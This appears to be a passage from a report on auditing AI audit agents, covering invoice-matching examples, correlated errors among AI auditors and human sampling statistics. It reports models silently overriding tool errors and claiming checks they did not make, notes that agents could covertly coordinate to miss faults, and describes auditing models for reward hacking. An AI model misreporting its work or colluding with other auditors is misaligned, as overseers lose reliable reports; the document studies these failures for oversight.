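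Ghanem and Al-Bander give two examples of that further problem from Certisyn, a vendor of verification services that keeps a register of 3,413 public addresses and had observed them 4,734 times. Certisyn had to exclude 82 addresses because its readings may have been partial. For 74 of these, the reading was exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit at which the instrument stops reading. The other eight exceeded that size after decompression, although the instrument had cut off the incoming data at the limit. The vendor could produce a fingerprint of a truncated page inside attested hardware, sign it and have it witnessed. The fingerprint would be genuine and reach level 3, but it would be evidence about only the first part of the page.

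The second example concerns 298 pages whose fingerprint changed between observations. The number of bytes stayed the same in 294 of them, so a check that compared lengths would have missed nearly 99% of the changes. Some of those changes may have been trivial, such as a new timestamp, so the figure doesn't show how many important changes such a check would miss. It shows that a check can observe every page in full and still look at the wrong property. A vendor took these measurements on its own register, not on AI audits, but an audit agent that reads long contracts through a tool with a size limit could easily run into the problem in the first example.

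Their remedy, which they take from the same vendor, is for each record that supports a conclusion to declare its scope in three parts:

- whether the observation finished;
- which population it came from;
- what was left out, with a reason for each kind of exclusion.

A record that does not declare its scope can support conclusions only about the part of the process that someone observed. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep this declaration separate from the four levels because the completeness of an observation does not determine how well its record is protected. They want the audit report to give the share of important records that declare their scope.

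In the invoice example, a declaration might read: "The register lists 50,000 invoices. The agent read 49,640 to the last page and excluded 300 because they were password-protected. The reading tool cut off the other 60." A reader then knows that the audit offers no assurance about 300 invoices and only partial assurance about another 60. A statement that the agent had processed the month's invoices would have hidden these gaps. The agent's operator could still declare a false population, but the declaration helps because it makes a specific claim that someone can compare with the mailroom's register.

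### Whether the agent carried out the check

Logs of agent runs are long, so readers often rely on software that summarises them with labels such as "verified". Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, tested whether such labels match what the agent did. They gave language models arithmetic word problems and a calculator, and corrupted each calculator result with probability 0.15. They changed whole numbers by one or two or swapped two neighbouring digits, and shifted other numbers by 5%. They told the models to use the calculator but did not warn them that it might be wrong. In the main experiment, they ran eight models on 500 problems twice each, which gave up to 1,000 traces (records of single runs) per model. Because they logged both the true and the corrupted results, they knew exactly when the calculator had given a model a wrong answer.

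One detector counted a re-check whenever the model sent the calculator an expression it had already sent. Another tracked whether the model went on to use the corrupted value.

The most common gap between the two detectors was what Adeniji and colleagues call a silent override. In one trace, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. The model continued with 6, without calling the calculator again or mentioning the discrepancy, and got the final answer right. The second detector correctly recorded that the wrong value was not used in later steps, while the first recorded no check. Silent overrides occurred in every model. They made up between 10% (nemotron-3-ultra) and 85% (Mistral-Large-3) of the corrupted results whose effect the researchers could trace. These percentages are approximate, because two people who later reviewed a sample without seeing the labels disagreed with some of the detector's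 silent-override labels and found overrides it had missed.

Final accuracy did not show how differently the models treated the calculator. Llama-3.1-70B never repeated a calculation and used the corrupted value in 100 of 159 traceable cases, while Gemma-4-31B used it in only 16 of 602 cases. Llama's accuracy was 77.4% when its first calculator result was uncorrupted and 23.6% when that result was corrupted.

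The label also depended on the version of the detector. After a first human review, the researchers improved the detector that followed corrupted values and ran it again on the same pilot traces. For nemotron-3-ultra, inconclusive cases fell from 56 to 6 out of 155, although the model's behaviour had not changed.

A second task is closer to auditing. Five of the models answered chemistry questions by looking up molecular energies in a database, and they could not work out the right values themselves. They used a wrong retrieved value in 681 of 702 traceable cases and repeated a corrupted lookup in only 2 of 718. They also stopped repeating corrupted calculations, which three of them had done in 41–70% of cases on the arithmetic task. An audit agent that receives £4,200 from text-recognition software is in much the same position as these models. It may notice if the figure conflicts with the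 purchase order, but if the order is also for £4,200, it has no reason to doubt the figure. Evidence that an agent checks its arithmetic is therefore weak evidence that it checks what it reads.

To test whether the "verified" label was reliable, one of the researchers reviewed 90 traces from a pilot with 30 problems per model. For 81 of them, the reviewer's judgment of whether the model had checked its work could be compared with the detector's. The counts below are calculated from the totals in the paper.

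| | Reviewer: checked | Reviewer: did not check |
|---|---|---|
| Detector: checked | 4 | 12 |
| Detector: did not check | 2 | 63 |

They agree on 67 of 81 traces, or 82.7%. That sounds respectable, but most models did not check, so two people who answered "did not check" most of the time would agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

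A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The detector labeled 16 of the 81 traces "checked", and the reviewer labeled 6. If their labels had been independent, they would have agreed on 75.8% of traces, and they actually agreed on 82.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.827 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758), or about 0.29, which Adeniji and colleagues call only fair agreement. A detector that never reported a check would have agreed with the reviewer on 75 traces, more than the real detector did, but its kappa would have been zero.

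The first row of the table matters most to someone reading an audit log. The reviewer agreed with the detector on only 4 of the 16 traces it labelled as checked. The detector counted any repeated calculation as a check, including those of a model stuck in a loop. In the two cases it missed, the model had explained why a result was wrong without recalculating it.

The reviewer hand-picked the traces and could see the automatic labels. But the two people who reviewed 40 randomly chosen traces without seeing the labels agreed with the detector no better. Their kappas with the detector were 0.28 and −0.18, and their kappa with each other was 0.29. So part of the trouble is that people disagree about what counts as checking. An audit firm that wants to report how many matches its agent verified should first say what the agent has to do for a match to count as verified. Adeniji and colleagues recommend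 that every such label come with the evidence for it, any human corrections, and a note of whether the question applied to that run and whether the run was cut short.

### What the agent's stated reasoning adds

Most logs also contain the agent's explanation of its verdicts, which is often the easiest part to read. A log can show that the agent produced the explanation, but that doesn't mean the explanation describes what led to the verdict. The silent overrides are some evidence that it may not. Claude Opus 4.8 silently replaced a wrong calculator result in 260 of 460 traceable cases. In each, according to the detector, the text around the calculation didn't mention the discrepancy that had led the model to replace the result, so someone relying on that text would have believed the calculator was working.

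These omissions are not necessarily deceptive, and the count is probably too high, because the detector looked for particular phrases in the text the provider returned, and a model may have noted the error in reasoning the provider withheld. But other work supports the finding. Adeniji and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Cheng, Pan and Amiri on how models choose between what they remember and what a tool returns, and a 2026 paper by Mittal, who changed one tool result in runs that had otherwise succeeded. In most of Mittal's runs the agent recovered, often without acknowledging the earlier error.

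An agent can also overstate its work in an explanation. In the pilot, 3 of Claude Opus 4.8's 30 traces contained a phrase such as "double-check" but no repeated calculation. The model may have checked the figure without the tool, but a reader can't tell from the log.

Readers seem to give an agent's own words more credit than they deserve. Dai and colleagues asked three language models to quote the passages that supported their conclusions about a run, and to say whether each passage rested on anything besides the agent's own words. The models overstated the share of passages that did by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. When the log contained an invented sentence and the researchers asked one of the models only what had happened in the run, it quoted that sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times. When they asked it directly whether the record was faithful, it objected all 14 times,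 but it also objected to 5 of 13 honest records.

Stated reasoning is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. Suppose the agent that handled the consulting firm's $45,000 invoice writes that it ignored the procurement flag because reviews begin at $50,000. A reader who knows that the current threshold is $25,000 has found an error, even if the explanation leaves out other things that influenced the agent. If the agent instead writes that the amounts match and everything is in order, the reader learns much less, because the agent would probably have written the same about an invoice it had misread.

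### The 50 misread invoices

Suppose all 50 of the faulty invoices that the company's agent cleared are misread scans, like the one for £42,000, and that the company has the best log available. The agent runs on attested hardware, an outside witness holds the fingerprints, and the declared scope covers every page of all 50,000 invoices and agrees with the mailroom's register. The company can show that the agent opened every invoice, extracted an amount and compared it with the order.

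The miss rate is still 10%. The log entry for the £42,000 invoice shows an extracted amount of £4,200, an order for £4,200 and a match. That entry looks no different from those for the 48,950 sound invoices that the agent also cleared. If the text-recognition software gives each reading a confidence score, low scores may point to a few of the 50 misses, but a misreading with a high score would not stand out. Moving from level 1 to level 3 would not find any of the misses, because nobody tampered with anything.

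The log becomes more useful once someone has opened a scan and found the first error. It records which version of which software read the amount, so the company can list every other invoice from the same supplier that went through it. If the software drops a zero whenever that supplier's logo overlaps the total, finding one error could help the company find a dozen more.

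## Using a second automated auditor to check the first

The 50 misread invoices look like sound ones in the agent's log, so finding them requires opening the scans. People can afford to open only a small share of the scans, but a second AI agent could open all 50,000, probably for about what the first one costs. How many of the 50 it would find depends on which records it examines and how often it makes the same mistakes as the first agent.

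### What the second auditor examines

A company can give the second auditor the first agent's report, its process record or the underlying records.

| The second auditor examines | Errors it can catch | Errors it will usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| The report | Totals that don't add up, verdicts that contradict their stated reasons, invoices missing from the list | Any error that leaves the report consistent |
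| The process record | Skipped steps, failed tool calls, warnings the agent ignored | Misread data, if the log contains only the misread value |
| The underlying records | Misread amounts, wrong matches, faults behind a skipped step | Forged records, errors in a rule that both auditors apply, faults that both overlook |

For the consulting firm's $45,000 invoice, a second agent that reads only the report will find that the amounts match. One that reads the log can also find the procurement flag, but it will object only if it has the current review threshold. The second agent has to open the scan to catch the misreading of the £42,000 invoice.

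The second auditor also has to read the scan in a different way. If both agents get the amount from the same text-recognition software, both will compare £4,200 with £4,200, even if they run on models from different companies. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates this problem with three-reviewer panels that fail when at least two reviewers fail. When the reviewers shared a faulty observation, the panel's failure rate on unsafe tasks rose from 0.4% to 99.6%. A shared fault in a computation raised it from 0.2% to 82.2%. These jumps are large partly because of the simulation's settings, since a single reviewer already failed on 71% to 96% of tasks once a shared fault was present. But the simulation shows that a majority vote helps little when the voters rely on the same bad input.

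### How often both auditors miss the same fault

Suppose two auditors each miss a share *p* of the real faults. For a fault chosen at random, let *M*₁ be 1 if the first auditor misses it and 0 otherwise, and define *M*₂ in the same way for the second. The covariance of *M*₁ and *M*₂ is P(both miss) − *p*², and each has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Their correlation is therefore

*r* = [P(both miss) − *p*²] / [*p*(1 − *p*)],

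which rearranges to

P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

With no correlation, the auditors both miss *p*² of the faults. With perfect correlation they both miss *p*, and the second auditor adds nothing.

In the invoice example, *p* is 10%, so independent auditors would both miss 1% of the 500 faults, or 5. If their misses have a correlation of 0.44, roughly what researchers have measured among language models on some tasks, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or 4.96%, which leaves about 25 faults undetected.

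The second auditor finds 450 of the 500 faults whether or not its misses are correlated with the first auditor's, so testing it alone would not reveal the correlation. Its value as a check depends on how many of the 50 faults missed by the first auditor it finds. It misses a share *p* + *r*(1 − *p*) of them, which is 10% if the auditors' misses are independent but about 50% if the correlation is 0.44.

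Two agents built on the same model family may do worse. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider a case in which 90% of the second auditor's misses share a cause with the first's. Both auditors then miss 45 faults for shared reasons, and coincidence adds almost none to that total. The 90% is an assumption. At 80% the total would be about 40, and at 95% about 48.

### Why misses coincide

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program and the system combines their outputs, in the hope that the versions will fail on different inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 versions written independently to one specification. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

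Eckhardt and Lee, and later Littlewood and Miller, showed in theory how this can happen without any shared code. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programs tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose that 450 of the 500 faulty invoices are clear scans, on which any auditor misses the fault 5% of the time, and 50 are faded scans, on which the miss rate is 55%. The overall miss rate is still 10%. Two auditors working separately will both miss about 16 faults, 1 on the clear scans and 15 on the faded ones, rather than the 5 expected from the overall miss rate alone.

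Language models have further reasons to fail together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that models used as judges share pretraining data, model families and later training. Agents could also covertly coordinate to miss the same problems. The N-version question has come up again with programs written by language models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to test whether these programs fail independently.

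Buying the second agent from another company may help less than expected. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Sharing a provider or an architecture made errors more similar, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. The two best models on the market may therefore have much the same weaknesses.

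### Nine judges with about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information a panel of nine models from seven families provides. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

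The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. To express this as a number of independent judges, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling. If *n* judges have the same error rate *p* and pairwise correlation *r*, the variance of their average error is [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]. Independent judges would have the same variance if their number were

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

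For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.18. Adding judges without limit would raise it only towards 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel, though identifying the best judge requires the correct answers. Statistical methods that weight the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even when Kohli used correct answers to set the weights. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

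Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looked. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 for same-family pairs to 0.39. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, with the highest correlation, 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

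The effective number rose only to 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and where the judges' "errors" were therefore less likely to be reasonable readings. On another task, in which the judges chose the better of two responses and there were definite answers, the panel was 92.7% accurate, the average correlation was 0.44 and the effective number was 1.99.

These figures may not carry over to audits. The judges classified short texts and did not search records, and most of them were no longer leading models by late 2026. Kohli's correlations also cover errors of every kind, while the joint miss rate depends on how the auditors behave on real faults. If the correlations did carry over, the range of 0.33 to 0.46 across Kohli's tests would mean that two auditors both miss about 20 to 26 of the 500 faults.

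### What a third auditor or a ninth could add

The company wants to know how many faults no auditor on a panel will catch, but the effective number only describes how much an average varies.

Ghanem and Al-Bander address that with a model from reliability engineering. A share *γ* of faults triggers a cause common to all the auditors, such as a blind spot in the model they run on, and every one of them misses those faults. Each auditor independently misses a share *q* of the rest. The chance that *k* auditors all miss a fault is then

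*γ* + (1 − *γ*)*q*ᵏ.

As *k* grows, the second term vanishes but *γ* remains, so *γ* is a floor on the panel's miss rate. A miss rate of 10% and a correlation of about 0.44 imply a *γ* of 4.6%, so in the invoice example 23 faults would get past a panel of any size.

Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, objected that the floor could be much lower. The correlation comes from comparing auditors two at a time, which isn't enough to determine what would happen with three or more. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this objection. Toeda's alternative model has no common blind spot, and its faults range smoothly from easy to hard. Both models fit the same miss rate and correlation. In the invoice example, they predict the following numbers of faults missed by every auditor.

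| Auditors | Common blind spot | Varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 23 | 16 |
| 9 | 23 | 5 |

The pairwise data are therefore consistent with any floor from zero to 4.6%. A company with nine auditors might be missing 23 faults or 5. Testing three auditors on known faults would help to distinguish these models but wouldn't be conclusive, because a model with a 1% floor predicts 17 joint misses, nearly the same as the model with no floor.

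Chen (2026), in *A Co-Failure Ceiling on Routing, Voting, and Mixture-of-Agents Across 67 Frontier Models*, makes the same point about systems that combine several models. A system that always returns one of its members' answers can't be right when all of them are wrong. Two sets of models can have the same accuracies and pairwise correlations but differ in how often all their members are wrong at once, so one has to count those cases directly.

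One also has to read the shared failures. Chen's project page, *CO · FAILURE*, reports that every model initially appeared to fail the same 17 questions in a mathematics test. Correcting for answers that had been cut off removed one of them. The other 16 were all grading errors, with reference answers such as "864 inches²" that no response could match. A fault that every auditor appears to miss may likewise be a mistake in the list of faults.

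Engineers try to keep the share of failures with a common cause very low in redundant safety systems. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an international standard, IEC 61508, under which the expected share is 0.5% to 5% for diverse programmable electronics. They read Kohli's panel as allowing a share of up to 46%. They therefore recommend adding a check that uses no learned model, such as a hand-written program that compares invoice numbers and amounts. Such a program can't share a language model's blind spots, but it can still inherit errors from the agent's text-recognition software or from an outdated procedure that its programmers also followed.

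### Why agreement is not accuracy

Companies can easily see how often two auditors agree, but they rarely know which faults both missed. High agreement can mean that the second auditor adds little. In the invoice example, where each auditor always finds 450 of the 500 faults, agreement on the faulty invoices rises as the second auditor catches fewer of the faults the first missed.

| | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.44 | 90% of misses share a cause |
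|---|---|---|---|
| Faults both find | 405 | 425 | 445 |
| Faults only one finds | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Faults both miss | 5 | 25 | 45 |
| Agreement on the 500 faults | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| Capture-recapture estimate of faults both miss | 5 | 1.5 | 0.06 |

The last row uses a method that biologists developed for counting animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. A small overlap suggests a large population. For two auditors,

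estimated faults both miss = (found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both.

If the auditors' misses are independent, this gives 45 × 45 / 405, or 5, which is correct. If the misses have a correlation of 0.44, it gives 25 × 25 / 425, or about 1.5, but the true figure is 25. The company would then conclude that the two auditors had found nearly everything.

The estimate is still useful as a minimum, though it provides no upper limit. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove that the true number is at least this high if the faults one auditor finds are at least as likely to be found by the other as the faults the first misses. In their example, three AI reviewers nominate papers for human experts. Their nominations overlap so little that the reviewers must have missed at least 150 acceptable papers, more than the 120 they found.

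The formula no longer gives even a minimum if the auditors specialise. Suppose one agent tests prices and the other tests deliveries. Each finds 250 faults, with only 10 in common, and together they miss 10. The formula gives an estimate of 240 × 240 / 10, or 5,760 missed faults.

Chang and Zhang also prove that no statistic about the agents' verdicts can distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one if all the agents judge from the same representation of the items. For example, text-recognition software could produce identical data in two months, even though the data match the scans in one month and contain 50 misreadings in the other. Agents that see only the data will give the same verdicts in both months, so they will agree just as often, however many agents there are. To tell the months apart, somebody has to use the underlying records to check items that the agents cleared.

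Agents can also agree closely because they have the correct answers to check against. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three language models judged whether a review had detected an error that researchers had put into a paper. The models had a list of the errors, and their verdicts had correlations of 0.90 to 0.93. An agreement rate alone doesn't show whether agents agree because they were given the answers or because they share a blind spot.

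### An AI audit of a research review

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent audits the work of others. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models search for experiments on collaboration between people and AI, decide which to include, extract the results and combine them. An audit agent running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 then rechecks a random sample of 30 papers at each of three stages.

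| Stage | Audit result | Nature of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Screening titles and abstracts | 90% agreement | Borderline cases |
| Reviewing full papers | 83% agreement | The audit agent could not get the full text |
| Extracting results | No incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size | None |

An observed agreement of 90% on 30 papers is compatible with a true rate of about 74% to 97%, and 83% with a true rate of about 66% to 93%. Most papers were also ineligible. The screening agent rejected about 84% of the 15,495 records it screened, and the reviewing agent rejected about 83% of the rest. An audit agent that rejected everything would therefore be expected to agree with the screening agent about 84% of the time and with the reviewing agent about 83% of the time. The real audit agent surely did better, since it apparently agreed with every full-text decision it could check.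 But the agreement percentages don't measure how many eligible papers both agents rejected.

The extraction audit is more persuasive because the auditing agent checked the recorded numbers field by field. It provides less evidence about whether the extraction agent overlooked any results.

Vaccaro and colleagues also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. They describe this as a sanity check, not a formal reliability study, and give no agreement figures. They acknowledge that agreement with the audit agent doesn't establish accuracy, that models from different families may make similar errors, and that larger independent audits are needed. These cautions fit the evidence better than the paper's description of the agent audits as showing "high inter-rater reliability".

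Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The post notes that Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so they were rating work done by models of their own family. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research finding that language models prefer text they might have written themselves. The raters could therefore overstate Claude's role, and a second Claude model might well make the same mistake. The best test would be for people to rate a sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

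### When a critique is easier to check than the original work

Automated review is most promising where checking a claim takes less skill than making it. Suppose the agent flags an invoice for 100 units because the delivery note lists only 80. A second agent objects that a later note covers the other 20. A reviewer can settle the dispute by opening only that later note, although the original finding took a search through many records.

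Some researchers hope that this pattern continues, so that judging a critique is easier than the original task, and judging a critique of the critique is easier still. People or weaker models could then supervise agents whose work they couldn't do themselves. This hope is reasonable when each objection refers to something the reviewer can look up. On such tasks, even a second auditor that is fairly correlated with the first can be worth using. In the invoice example, a second auditor with a correlation of 0.44 would halve the number of missed faults.

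The pattern does not hold for cleared invoices, because a critic, like a human reviewer, can confirm that such an invoice is sound only by repeating the match.

A critic can also dismiss a valid objection. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares how experts and GPT-5.4, acting as a "meta-reviewer", judged points made in reviews of scientific papers. The model rejected 41 points that both experts considered correct, and accepted 13 that both considered incorrect. It also misjudged the significance of 56 points that it had rightly accepted. It repeatedly dismissed points on partial evidence, and was more likely to do this when a person had written the point than when an AI had. These are counts of errors, not error rates, so they don't show how good the model was overall. They suggest that judging a critique remains hard when the relevant evidence is scattered through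 a long paper.

In an audit, such mistakes could turn found faults into missed ones. If a second agent reviews the 1,000 flagged invoices and wrongly dismisses 5% of the 450 real faults, it adds 22 or 23 misses to the original 50. A company can avoid this by letting the second agent add flags but not remove them, though staff will then have more false flags to clear.

Repeating the critique with the same model is unlikely to help much. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, analyses a model that repeatedly evaluates its own work with the same blind spots. Under its assumptions, growing confidence reflects those blind spots rather than independent evidence that the answer is right. For example, an agent could read the £42,000 invoice as £4,200 five times by repeating the same error, so the agreement between its readings would not confirm the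 amount.

### How the auditor's context changes its findings

An audit agent's results also depend on what its operators give it. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with Petri, a tool for auditing language models. In Petri, an auditor model invents a scenario and tries to provoke a particular behaviour in a target model. Judge models then score the result from 1 to 10.

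Slater and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors, and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets. They studied three kinds of behaviour in coding tasks and usually ran 20 audits for each combination. Some auditors received no extra material, while others received either an open-source codebase, to make their scenarios more realistic, or transcripts of the target model from an earlier, related test.

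The clearest effects were on reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible tasks. With the codebase, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of models and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. The other two pairs scored near the minimum with or without it. With the transcripts, scores rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The target models had not changed, so this is the ambiguity Park and colleagues warned of when repeated audits give different results.

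An abstract describing the related test, with no transcripts, produced most of the increase. The researchers had expected transcripts to help by showing how the target behaves, but the auditors may have benefited mainly from a better description of what to look for. The increase disappeared when the researchers framed the behaviour differently, while the codebase's effect recurred in three of four pairs. Neither resource consistently affected the other two behaviours, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions.

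Context also affected whether some audits took place. In the tests of harmful compliance, a safety filter blocked GPT-5.6 Sol's work as a possible cybersecurity risk when the model had no extra material or had the transcripts, but not when it had the codebase. A company that counted blocked audits as clean would overstate how safe the target was.

Provoking bad behaviour is a different task from matching invoices, so the size of these effects may not carry over. The sensitivity could be useful, because two agents with different instructions may overlook different faults. But it is also a reason not to show the second agent the first agent's verdicts. An agent that has just read that £4,200 matches £4,200 may look less carefully at the scan. A company can test for this by giving the second agent the same set of invoices with known faults in two fresh sessions, one with the first agent's verdicts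 and one without.

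## Human sampling against the underlying records

People who open the scans can find misreadings that both agents missed. If they re-perform a random sample of the matches, they can also estimate an upper limit on the number of missed faults. This limit is easy to calculate, but it is misleading if they draw or review the sample badly.

### The procedure, step by step

1. List the population from a source that the agent does not control, such as the mailroom's register of invoices. Staff who sample from the agent's own log can never draw an invoice that the log leaves out.
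2. Include cleared items. Checking the 1,000 flagged invoices told the company almost nothing about the miss rate.
3. Wait until the agent has committed its verdicts, then draw the sample at random. An operator who knew the sample in advance could give those invoices extra attention. Random selection also stops staff from favouring short or familiar invoices, which would make the agent look better than it is. To stop anyone changing verdicts after the draw, the company can first send a fingerprint of the verdict file to an outside witness.
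4. Have a person repeat each match from the scan, the order and the delivery record, without seeing the agent's verdict or the data it extracted. A reviewer who starts from the agent's figure of £4,200 will repeat its mistake, and one who has seen the verdict may not look very hard.
5. Settle disagreements by giving the records to a second person, who doesn't know which answer came from the agent. This keeps a reviewer's slip from counting against the agent, and makes it harder for the agent's owner to explain real faults away. The second person should also look at some cases where the reviewer and the agent agreed, since both could be wrong.
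6. Calculate the largest number of missed faults that is consistent with the result. People can easily take "no errors in 300 invoices" to mean that there are hardly any errors, and the limit shows how many there could be.

### What a clean sample supports

If a share *p* of the cleared invoices is faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When that chance is 5% or less, a clean sample is good evidence that the true rate is below *p*. The sample size therefore has to satisfy

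*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For a limit of 1%, this gives 299 items. A reviewer who catches only a share *c* of the faults sees them at a rate of *cp*, so *cp* replaces *p* in the formula.

| 95% upper limit on the fault rate | Sample size if the reviewer catches every fault | Sample size if the reviewer catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 37,446 |

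As a rule of thumb, finding no errors in a sample of *n* items supports an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the error rate. The same problem arises in medicine when a treatment has harmed none of the few patients who have tried it. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) cites "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?", a 1983 medical article on the problem by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

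If the company's staff re-perform 300 cleared invoices and find no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate is 0.99%, so the 49,000 cleared invoices could still contain about 487 missed faults. Staff checked every flag, so the 450 confirmed faults are known. On that limit, the agent found at least 450 / (450 + 487), or 48%, of all faults. The true figure in this example is 90%, with 50 faults missed, but the sample is too small to show it. About 74% of such samples would contain no faults if the agent had missed 50, and about 6% would contain none if it had missed 450.

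A sample of 3,000 does much better. On average it would contain three of the 50 missed faults. If staff find three, their best estimate is 49 missed faults and the upper limit is about 127, so the agent found at least 78% of all faults. This limit depends on disagreements being settled honestly. If staff dismissed two of the three faults as technicalities, the upper limit would fall to about 77 missed faults.

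The formula assumes the sample is a small part of the population. In a population of 49,000 invoices, a limit of 0.01% means fewer than five faults, and a clean sample of about 22,000 would support that limit. That is still nearly half the invoices, so planting known faults is usually a more practical way to test for very rare faults.

The relevant catch rate is the share of the agent's misses that the reviewer would catch. In the earlier example with clear and faded scans, a human second auditor would catch 90% of all faults but only about 68% of the 50 that the agent missed. The company would then need a clean sample of 443 to support a limit of 1%.

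### Sampling more where faults are likely

Staff can improve on a simple random sample if they have some idea where the misses are. In stratified sampling, they divide the cleared invoices into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. For example, the text-recognition software might have given low confidence scores to 4,000 cleared invoices that contain 30 of the 50 missed faults, while the other 45,000 contain the remaining 20.

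A simple random sample of 3,000 invoices would turn up about three missed faults, whereas a sample of 800 low-confidence invoices and 2,200 others would turn up about seven. The typical sampling error (standard error) in the estimated number of missed faults would fall from about 28 to about 23. Staff would have to re-perform about 4,400 invoices to match that with a simple random sample. The gain is limited because the 20 faults among the other 45,000 invoices are still hard to count.

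The company has to weight the results because each low-confidence invoice in the sample stands for five invoices, and each of the others stands for about 20. Six faults among the low-confidence invoices and one among the others therefore suggest about 50 missed faults. Someone who applied the sample's overall rate of seven in 3,000 would estimate 114.

Staff can check a small, risky stratum in full. If the agent reports that it skipped 300 password-protected invoices and read only part of another 60, they can match all 360 by hand. They still need to sample the invoices that seem safe, because a sample puts no upper limit on how many errors there could be in a stratum it doesn't cover.

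### Correcting the agent's totals

A small human sample can also correct statistics based on many automated verdicts. Researchers have worked on this mostly for "LLM-as-a-judge" evaluations, where one language model marks another's answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the raw marks can be misleading. If a judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, the average mark overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%.

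They correct this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. In terms of an audit, it is

true fault rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-flag rate).

The company's agent flags 2% of invoices, with a false-flag rate of 1.1% and a miss rate of 10%. The formula gives a true fault rate of 1%, or 500 faults. If the company wrongly put the miss rate at 50%, it would calculate about 909 faults. The accuracy of the correction therefore depends on the estimate of the miss rate. Lee and colleagues calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the human-labelled sample.

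They also recommend starting with a pilot of about ten correct and ten incorrect answers, then collecting more labels of whichever type would reduce the uncertainty most. This works for an evaluator who has plenty of both types, but an auditor usually can't do it because nobody knows which of the cleared invoices are faulty.

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine the two sources. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a version of it, which for an audit becomes

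estimated fault rate = human fault rate in the sample + *λ* × (flag rate in the population − flag rate in the sample).

Imagine that staff re-perform 3,000 matches drawn from all 50,000 invoices and find 33 faults, a rate of 1.1%. The agent had flagged 66 of the 3,000, or 2.2%, compared with 2% of the whole population. The sample therefore happens to contain too many flagged invoices and probably too many faults. To adjust for this, the method multiplies the difference in flag rates by a number *λ*, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Here *λ* is about 0.45, so the estimate becomes 1.1% + 0.45 × (2.0% − 2.2%), or 1.01%. That is about 505 faults, compared with 550 from the human sample alone.

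The correction uses a random sample well, but when flags are this rare, the company can put the same effort to better use.

| Use of 3,000 human re-checks | Standard error of the estimated number of faults |
|---|---|
| Random sample of all invoices | 88 |
| The same sample, corrected with the agent's verdicts | 68 |
| All 1,000 flagged invoices and 2,000 cleared ones | 34 |

Once staff have checked every invoice the agent flagged, only the cleared invoices remain uncertain. The agent gave all of these the same verdict, so staff can't use the verdicts to tell which are faulty. A confidence score from the agent could help if it were lower for the invoices the agent misread.

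### Elusion tests in litigation

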